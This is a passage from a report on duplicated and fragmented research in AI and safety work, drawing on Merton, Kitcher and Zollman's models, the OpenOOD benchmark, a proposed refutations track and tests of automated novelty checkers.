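Authors often call a similar paper *concurrent work* if it appeared too close to their own to have influenced it. The label tells readers that the other paper exists, but a cut-off of a fixed number of months covers more papers as the literature grows. At the January rates given above, each month covered about 5,500 computer science papers in 2022 and more than 10,400 in 2026, so the same rule lets authors leave nearly twice as many papers out of their comparisons.

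Posting quickly also has large benefits for cumulative progress. Anyone can read a preprint without a subscription, and other researchers can test its claims months before a conference publishes it. Authors can post replications and negative results that reviewers might reject for lack of novelty. Preprints also make some duplicated work easier to avoid, because two teams could otherwise spend a year on the same problem without knowing about each other.

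arXiv has made it harder to post one kind of paper that helps readers connect this research. In October 2025, its notice *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that survey articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. Surveys bring scattered results together, and position papers often argue about definitions. Under this rule, the two 2021 surveys that compared the different names for detecting unfamiliar inputs would have needed a journal's or conference's approval before they could appear on arXiv.

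Under the rule, a researcher who gives an old method a new name can post the paper without waiting for peer review, but one who writes a survey showing that the two methods are the same has to wait. The delay matters most in a fast-growing field, where a survey can be out of date by the time reviewers accept it.

The case for the survey rule is reasonable, since AI tools make superficial surveys easy to produce and a large number of them would hide the good ones. Volunteers check arXiv's submissions, which generated almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026. Avasthi accepts that the pressure is real but considers both the survey rule and the monthly limit gatekeeping, and objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare.

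Authors can still post surveys elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, offers Stanford researchers a permanent identifier for surveys and position papers that arXiv won't yet accept. But a survey helps connect two groups of researchers only if both find it, and they are more likely to look on arXiv than in one university's repository.

### Safety research

None of these citation studies separates safety research from the rest of AI. arXiv's machine learning and AI categories contain many safety papers, but the averages would look much the same even if safety researchers had quite different citation habits. The ACL Anthology covers language research. The largest studies of famous papers end in 2014 or 2019, before much of the current work on language models.

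Safety papers might cite more recent work than other AI papers simply because many of their topics are new. A paper on letting a classifier decline to answer has direct predecessors from the 1950s, but a paper on chatbot hallucinations has few even from the 1990s. Averaging the age of references across the whole field would mix old topics with new ones.

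## When is duplicated or separate work useful?

Researchers who can't keep up with a fast-growing literature will probably unknowingly repeat some earlier work. But several sociologists and philosophers of science have argued that repeated or separate work can help a field.

### Independent discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton thought independent discovery was normal. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

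Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, criticised research funders' growing concern about "wasteful duplication". One of his reasons was that nobody knows in advance how many people must work on a hard problem before someone solves it. Suppose each team has an independent 30% chance of success. One team will probably fail, but with five teams there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. There is a 47% chance that two or more succeed, and the extra successes will look like waste afterwards. The fifth team adds seven percentage points to the chance of at least one success, while the tenth adds only one. Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems. He also thought there was an optimum amount of it, though he couldn't say how to calculate it.

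Merton also pointed out that a published discovery can go unnoticed, so an idea that several people find is less likely to be lost. Independent discoveries tend to confirm each other. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a study supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One supportive study raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%, and two independent ones raise it to 94%. The second study adds much less if it could fail for the same reason as the first. For example, two hallucination studies that both use word overlap to label answers would share that measure's mistakes. Merton acknowledged that scientists have sometimes made the same error independently.

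His own subject shows that rediscovery doesn't guarantee progress. People had noticed multiple discoveries repeatedly over centuries, but he complained that the idea seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension".

The frequency of independent discovery is hard to measure. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) analysed more than 40 million articles and counted papers as multiple discoveries if they independently displaced the same older reference. It supports Merton's view that discoveries depend more on historical context than on individual genius, but not his statistical model of how often multiple discoveries occur. However, two papers can displace the same reference without reporting the same result. Another method is to find pairs of papers that later authors often cite together. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, explains that one such database can identify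 a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three other papers cite both. This excludes duplicates whose readers know only one of the two papers, and those cases matter most for judging fragmentation.

### Dividing researchers between methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher makes a different argument, about people who try different approaches to the same problem. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all use what they agree is the more promising of two methods, and they all fail because only the other method would have worked.

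In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new worker adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

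Suppose there are 50 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and *p* is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other. The table shows three ways to divide the chemists.

| How the chemists choose | Better method | Other method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 50 | 0 | 60% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 36 | 14 | 81% |
| Best possible division | 28 | 22 | 83% |

The prize goes to one person, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 50 chemists use the better method, each has a 1.2% chance. The first to switch to the other method would have a 2.9% chance, so selfish chemists spread out and the group benefits. But if a method needs a critical mass of people, nobody gains by switching alone, and Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory may have to move a whole group.

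The argument assumes that the chemists know roughly how many people are using each method and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Fragmentation can undermine the first assumption, and poor tests can undermine the second. The argument also does not support having 50 people use the same method under different names, because the different names do not make their work more diverse.

### Zollman's model

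In Kitcher's example, ambition keeps people working on different methods. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), showed that limited communication can do the same. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which scientists compare an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse:

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
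2. Those with a belief above 0.5 use the new treatment, and the rest use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. Each scientist sees their own results and those of the people they are connected to, and updates their belief by Bayes' theorem.
4. They repeat this until everyone uses the old treatment, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

If everyone goes back to the old treatment, nobody collects more evidence about the new one, so the group can never correct a mistake about it.

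Zollman gives an example with four researchers, whose degrees of belief that a new treatment is better than the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two try the new treatment. It is better, but both get slightly disappointing results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of both here was 16%. When all four researchers see both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and they abandon the better treatment for good. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing.

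Zollman simulated larger groups 10,000 times for each arrangement. Groups in which every scientist saw everyone's results reached a conclusion faster, but chose the worse treatment more often, than groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. In the ring, a run of unlucky results didn't turn everyone away from the better treatment at once.

But even the sparse networks in Zollman's model were connected, so good results could eventually reach everyone. He recommends limiting information when accuracy matters most, but "without making the network disconnected". His model therefore does not justify two separate literatures whose researchers never learn of each other's results.

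### How far does the result hold?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the two treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round. The better treatment should produce only one extra success per scientist per round, while luck typically changes a scientist's total by about 16.

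With ten scientists, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The ring also helped less in larger groups. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

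Separate work is most useful when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the methods. When the methods are that similar, choosing the wrong one does little harm each time someone uses it. Rosenstock and colleagues add that there are better ways to avoid a premature decision than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep testing both methods, or the field can demand more evidence before it settles on one.

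Later work mostly agrees. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five influences on a group's accuracy, including its size and the strength of its members' initial beliefs. It finds that reducing connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that improvements often use a lot of resources. Wu and O'Connor (2021) warn that whatever keeps scientists' practices diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews models and experiments and concludes that diversity is valuable for difficult problems but not for easy ones. In several experiments where people in networks searched for the best solution to a problem, groups sometimes did better when members could see less of each other's attempts.

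Groups that communicate regularly may still reach different conclusions if they share the wrong information. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates 16 chemists with two theories of burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid will lose mass, and the oxygen theory that it will gain mass. Half of the chemists measured a gain in mass, and the other half measured the gas absorbed, which both theories predict. When the groups shared only their estimates under each theory, the group measuring mass favoured oxygen and the group measuring gas favoured phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

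### Shared data, shared code and competition

The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning already has an unusually good system for building on earlier work. He says it depends on researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on a common task with a public leaderboard. Someone can then rerun a rival's experiment within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves.

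He argues that progress is slower when any of the three is missing. The Netflix Challenge had shared data and a common score, but the teams didn't widely share their code, so others couldn't easily build on it. In clinical research, patients' records are often private, so outsiders can't rerun a study even if they have its code. If researchers share data and code but have no common task, they have no agreed measure of improvement.

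Donoho credits these practices, more than deep learning itself, with AI's rapid progress. If he is right, fragmentation should do less damage in machine learning than in most sciences, because a researcher can improve on a method without knowing its history. But he offers this as an opinion, and he also describes enormous investment and growth in computing power over the same period, so his examples can't show how much each cause contributed.

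The system has weaknesses too. Donoho says the change "erases memories of much that came before". He also warns that a method can win a close competition by luck, and that competitions produce lasting knowledge only if a community examines the winning methods.

Some areas of safety research meet his conditions better than others. Research on classifier errors and unfamiliar inputs comes closest because it has standard datasets and benchmarks, although some published results are hard to reproduce even with the original code. Hallucination researchers share collections of questions but disagree about what to count as a hallucination, so two papers can use the same questions for different tasks. Interpretability researchers can repeat experiments on models with public weights, but not on models that companies keep private, and they have only recently begun to compete on common benchmarks. Much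 governance research has no task that could be scored.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee a good test. Researchers working on time-series anomaly detection had public data and a common score for years, but flagging points at random could score higher than using a real detector.

### When does separate work pay off?

Separate work is useful when researchers eventually compare the results. In his model of competing theories, Kitcher calls this moment "the time of reckoning". Two groups that use different names can still explore different ideas, but the names make it harder to notice that the ideas compete. For example, nobody could tell whether ConfidNet or Deep Gamblers was better at detecting errors until researchers tested both on the same data.

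Duplicated work is also a problem among researchers who model how beliefs spread. Zollman reports that one of their simplest models, in which people adopt the majority view among their neighbours, has many names and that researchers have reinvented it "too many times to count".

### Why unacknowledged repetition isn't replication

If two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, readers may never connect the results. Failures are even easier to miss, because a team that believes its idea is new knows of no published claim that its failure contradicts, and will probably abandon the idea without publishing. A failed attempt to replicate a known result is evidence against a published claim, although reviewers' preference for new findings can make that evidence hard to publish.

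A worthless idea can seem to have independent support. Suppose 40 teams try it under various names, and each has a 5% chance of getting a promising result by luck. The chance that at least two will get one is 60%. If only those teams publish, a reader who finds their papers will see what look like independent discoveries and none of the failures.

Massacci and Mbaka (2026), in *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"*, argue that somebody other than the inventor should test a new idea in software engineering. They want several teams to follow the same published plan, so that conflicting results are informative. They also mention a rule for internet standards, which requires two programs, written independently from the same specification, to work together. Two safety teams that have never heard of each other are just as independent, but they have no shared specification and never check whether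 their work fits together.

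## What helps separate literatures join?

Working separately is useful only if researchers eventually compare their results, so remedies for fragmentation should be judged by whether they get researchers to do that. The evidence is better for shared benchmarks than for new publishing rules, automated searches or joint venues.

### One test for several fields

In 2021, five tasks were grouped under the term "generalized OOD detection". Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) then introduced a common test for them in *OpenOOD*. Their program contained 35 methods, of which 22 came from OOD detection, four from anomaly detection, three from open-set recognition, and six from research on uncertainty and on *data augmentation*, which alters training images to make a classifier more robust. They compared the methods on nine benchmarks, using the same networks and training settings, and tried at most five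 values of any setting that needed tuning.

To include the anomaly detectors, they treated all the known classes as a single class. They couldn't test the other methods on the anomaly benchmark, because those methods need a classifier and the benchmark's images of factory products have no class labels.

The table gives average AUROCs for five of the methods. The "similar" images differ from the training images mainly in what they show, while the "very different" ones, such as textures, also look different.

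| Method | Original field | Withheld classes | Similar images | Very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | OOD detection | 0.839 | 0.862 | 0.886 |
| Nearest neighbours | OOD detection | 0.855 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| DRÆM | Anomaly detection | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.893 |
| Ensemble of networks | Uncertainty | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.911 |
| PixMix | Data augmentation | 0.841 | 0.888 | 0.935 |

DRÆM, a method built to find product defects, slightly beat softmax on very different images and did much worse on the rest. Tests from anomaly detection alone could not have shown this. The paper concludes that data augmentation was the most effective kind of method, but this conclusion depends on PixMix, since the other two augmentation methods scored below softmax on very different images (0.864 and 0.869). Each method also ran only once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

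*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added larger tests based on ImageNet and trained the networks three times in most of the smaller tests. No method was best on every test. In the main ImageNet results, a method called ASH scored highest on images very different from the training images, at 0.957, but it scored 0.785 on the equivalent CIFAR-10 test, where softmax scored 0.907.

The new version also reversed an earlier result. In 2022 Outlier Exposure scored 0.764 on images similar to CIFAR-10, well below softmax, and the first paper concluded that extra training data seemed unnecessary. In 2023 it scored 0.948, the highest in the main results. The 2022 score was most likely low because some training images meant to be unfamiliar showed known classes, so the method learned to be unsure about those classes. Zhang and colleagues removed such images, but they also fixed bugs, so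 the cause isn't certain. A researcher who trusted the first version would have dropped a method that worked well on this test.

Combining work from the fields produced at least one measurable gain. AugMix is a training technique designed to help classifiers cope with corrupted images, not to detect new classes. Using it with ASH raised the AUROC on images similar to ImageNet's from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result Zhang and colleagues had found.

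### How many researchers use it?

By June 2026, OpenOOD listed more than 60 methods and had 1,050 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's page. Other programmers had made 178 copies to work on. Hong Kong Baptist University's page for the first OpenOOD paper records 150 citations in the database Scopus. These numbers show that people know about the benchmark, but they don't measure what share of new papers use it.

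The early evidence on whether practice has changed is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of test data, even after the first version of OpenOOD came out. However, they were writing only about a year after that release, and many of the papers must have been under way before the benchmark existed. Repeating the count on papers from 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test.

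The list of methods also shows that the benchmark, though meant for several fields, has come to serve mainly OOD detection. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of OOD detection methods rose from 22 to 41, while anomaly detection methods went from four to five and open-set recognition methods stayed at three. That may partly reflect the merger of names described earlier, since someone who would once have called a method "open-set" may now call it "OOD". But the project also says that version 1.5 concentrates on four OOD benchmarks.

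### How a benchmark can preserve a mistake

A shared test makes results comparable even if it measures the wrong thing. For example, a detector's OpenOOD score doesn't improve when it catches a classifier's mistakes on familiar images. Once 60 methods have scores on one task, a researcher who switches to a different task can't compare new results with any of those scores.

The standard version also ignored changes in appearance. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes to the familiar images, most detectors lost more than 0.10 in AUROC on the harder ImageNet test, with softmax falling from 0.760 to 0.608. Detectors that scored well on the standard test were often rejecting pictures that the classifier might have labelled correctly.

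Li and colleagues argue that most detectors answer the wrong question. They also found that a distance-based detector improved by more than 0.10 on average when they kept only the features that best separated the familiar images from one set of unfamiliar ones, but those features made it worse at detecting other sets. A benchmark with a fixed list of test sets can therefore reward methods that suit those sets but do worse on others.

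The test data can be wrong too. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector of unfamiliar documents, far worse than guessing. The documents labelled unfamiliar were memos, but the model had trained on memos, so the test counted the detector's correct results as errors. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911.

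This fault seems to be rare in standard tests. Balachandran developed a check for it and applied it to 24 common pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data. The check flagged one, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pairing. A different fault has been more common. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Julian Bitterwolf and others, which found that in some widely used sets of "unfamiliar" images, more than half of the images showed objects from known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues made a cleaner set, which OpenOOD adopted. An advantage of a shared benchmark is that one repair reaches everyone who uses it.

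### A conference track for refutations

Published critiques can correct a flawed proof or show that a prizewinning idea is eight years old, which a benchmark can't do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, want conferences to publish such critiques. Researchers would submit critiques of other people's papers or their own, reviewers would check them, and the criticised paper's authors could take part in the review.

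The largest machine-learning conferences have no editors who can withdraw an accepted paper, and no regular way to attach a correction to it. The proposal cites a case of alleged duplication, in which a paper on an optimisation method won an award at ICML in 2023 and Francesco Orabona, a co-author of the proposal, argued that the paper's main contribution dated from eight years earlier. In another case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one because the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher announced this on Twitter but never published it, believing that other researchers wouldn't value a paper about it.

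Peer review doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a correction. A peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues blame the low visibility of *Distill*, the journal that published the critique. Publishing at a large conference would probably help, but critiques may attract fewer citations wherever they appear.

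A new track also faces practical objections. Schaeffer and colleagues say that conferences already lack qualified reviewers, and the track would need the same people. Authors under criticism know the work best but have an interest in the outcome. The track would also favour reports of failure. Its proposers rejected the name "Reproducibility" so that the track could cover papers whose results hold up but whose conclusions mislead, and it's hard to see where a successful replication would fit.

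The negative-results category that NeurIPS created in 2026 helps somewhat, but it requires high originality, so it is poorly suited to reports that someone else's result is not new. The proposal for a dedicated track acknowledges that its case still rests largely on anecdotes, and suggests a pilot to test whether the track works.

Conferences do already publish plenty of general criticism. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) classified 191 position papers, which argue for a view about the field:

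| Main claim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers should change an existing practice | 143 | 74.9% |
| Researchers should take up something new | 33 | 17.3% |
| Description of the field | 11 | 5.8% |
| Prediction | 4 | 2.1% |

A language model assigned these labels, and a person who labelled the papers without seeing its answers agreed 81% of the time. The sample leaves out rejected papers that their authors withdrew and papers that the organisers rejected without review, so it can't show what people submitted overall.

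Most of these papers criticise a general practice, such as relying on a worn-out benchmark, rather than check a particular result, so they don't fill the gap that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. They also seldom supply shared tools that would help two groups compare their work. Only three of the 191 papers had a released dataset as their main contribution. Yang, Li and Liu want conferences to ask for more papers that others can build on, as well as critiques.

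### Can software find the earlier paper?

Corrections are easier to make before publication, and an automated search could in principle show authors that their idea already exists. Liu and Zhai, whose analysis of ICLR reviews appeared earlier in this report, tested ten systems that judge novelty. They picked 100 papers on each of ten AI research topics and gave the systems a pool of earlier work for each paper. They then added material from the paper itself to the pool, which should lead a sensible system to rate the paper as less novel.

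The table shows how often five of the systems did. The first two turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and measure how close the paper's list is to the others. NovaScore uses language models to compare individual claims. The AI Scientist judge is a language model that searches the literature, and Liu and Zhai tested it on only three topics. The last system compares words.

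| Added to the pool | Nearest paper | Density of nearby papers | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | Word comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 99% | 73% | 70% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 99% | 97% | 49% | 73% | 60% |
| All its claims, word for word, in separate papers | 91% | 88% | 56% | 50% | 12% |
| A quarter of its claims, reworded, in separate papers | 66% | 53% | 43% | 50% | 2% |

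The systems in the table detect copies easily, and the first two also detect paraphrases easily. Ideas spread over several papers are much harder to detect. The nearest-paper system looks for one close match, and there may be none if five papers each contain a fifth of the idea. The system whose scores best matched reviewers' novelty ratings, which isn't in the table, detected exact copies only 28% of the time.

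OpenNovelty, another system left out of the table, checks a paper's contributions one by one and cites its evidence. It did better, identifying 76% to 78% of the cases with claims spread across papers and raising no false alarms on 99 unaltered ones. Liu and Zhai tested it on only 100 papers in two topics because of the cost, and they scored it differently, so its results aren't directly comparable.

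The systems did even worse on real cases. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty and named an earlier work. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the nearest-paper system's novelty score in only 25% of cases. It lowered NovaScore's score in 24% of cases but wrongly raised it just as often. The density system did about as badly as the nearest-paper system.

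The same experiment suggests that these tools, though poor at assessing novelty, are reasonably useful for choosing what to read. When the first system ranked the pool by similarity to the disputed paper, the work the reviewer had named typically ranked eighth, so an author who read the eight closest papers would have found it about half the time.

### Why different vocabularies defeat the search

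Liu and Zhai's pools contained one or two thousand papers that shared a topic label, plus the paper's own references. Liu and Zhai had to merge duplicate topic names before building the pools. A pool could easily lack a predecessor that another field had filed under a different name, so even these modest results probably overstate how well the systems would find such a predecessor.

A paraphrase is also an easier test than a change of field. Someone who paraphrases a paper on Outlier Exposure will probably still write about classifiers and unfamiliar images. The fairness and robustness papers that share an equation look much less alike, because one discusses loans and the other waterbirds. Comparing whole papers will mostly pick up that difference in topic. To find the match, a system would have to compare the equations or restate both problems in neutral terms.

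The literature search in *PRISM* has the same weakness, because it takes its search terms, including any new name for an old method, from the paper under review. Only one of the five automated reviewers that *PRISM* evaluated searched the literature.

Language models know many vocabularies and might connect separate literatures without a search, but their judgements of novelty are unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, from October 2026, gave six models abstracts from ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers had agreed about originality. In one test, the models saw two ideas and picked the more novel. When the prompt added that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, a model could change its choice on more than half of the same pairs.

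Giving the models related work to read didn't reliably help. When the models judged human-written ideas one at a time, adding five related abstracts raised one model's score by 6.0 points out of 100 and lowered another's by 2.4. More reasoning made some models better and others worse. The models are older than the best now available because the researchers needed models trained before the papers were submitted. Newer models may be more consistent, but someone would have to test them.

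This matters more as AI systems do more research. Many of these systems use a language model to decide which of their own ideas are new enough to pursue. Some only rank their ideas against each other, which can't show whether someone else has already had them. The models in the October study were also less reliable when choosing between a human idea and a machine-generated one. In a check on 30 difficult pairs, a computer science professor thought none of the generated ideas was novel. Those ideas came from one model given a one-line request, so they provide little evidence about the best systems. But a research system that relies on its own faulty novelty check could repeat old work under new names far faster than people do.

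None of these studies measured whether researchers who use such tools cite or test more prior work. A conference could find out by giving a random half of its authors a list of similar papers before the deadline, then comparing the two groups' final bibliographies and experiments.

### Agreed definitions and shared venues

The history of OpenOOD suggests that a common definition can indirectly help separate literatures join. The 2021 survey sorted the five tasks into one scheme, but the fields kept separate tests until the OpenOOD benchmark used that scheme to bring their methods together.

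Agreeing on the wording is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that even influential papers had never formally defined out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so they proposed that data are OOD if, roughly, nearly all of them fall where familiar data have almost no probability. The example used by critics of OOD detection, two overlapping bell curves, would not qualify. Badly blurred photographs of dogs would qualify if the training set contained nothing like them. Yet the benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues also ran, counts blurred dogs as familiar, so it doesn't match their definition.

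There is little evidence on whether shared venues help literatures join. Researchers from both interpretability communities now organise workshops and write surveys together, but none of the studies discussed earlier, whether of these communities or of safety and ethics research, measured whether a joint event led to more citations or collaborations between groups. Counting co-authored papers afterwards wouldn't settle this, because people who attend a joint workshop are probably already interested in the other community's work. A fairer test would compare how often narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected workshop applicants later cite the other community.

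### Who pays?

Shared benchmarks take their maintainers years of work, and OpenOOD's latest numbered release is still the one from June 2023. Running them also takes computing time. In OpenOOD's first version, softmax took 77 seconds on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and one training method took more than nine hours. Zhang and colleagues left three methods out of their ImageNet tests because they lacked the resources to run them. A shared test can therefore favour methods that need less computing and laboratories with more computers.

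A refutations track would take up reviewers' time and expose critics to retaliation, particularly students who criticise a famous laboratory. But the present system also burdens students. Schaeffer and colleagues say that junior researchers who fail to reproduce a famous result often get blamed for the failure or blame themselves.

Automated searches shift work to the people who check the output. The professor in the October study needed about five hours to check 30 pairs of ideas, or ten minutes a pair. A false alarm means an author has to argue with a reviewer, and if the search misses an earlier paper, that paper's authors lose the credit.

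Precise definitions make experiments longer. For example, the hallucination labels described earlier require about ten extra versions of every question a model gets wrong. Surveys that connect two vocabularies take months to write, and arXiv now requires computer scientists to get them through peer review before posting them.
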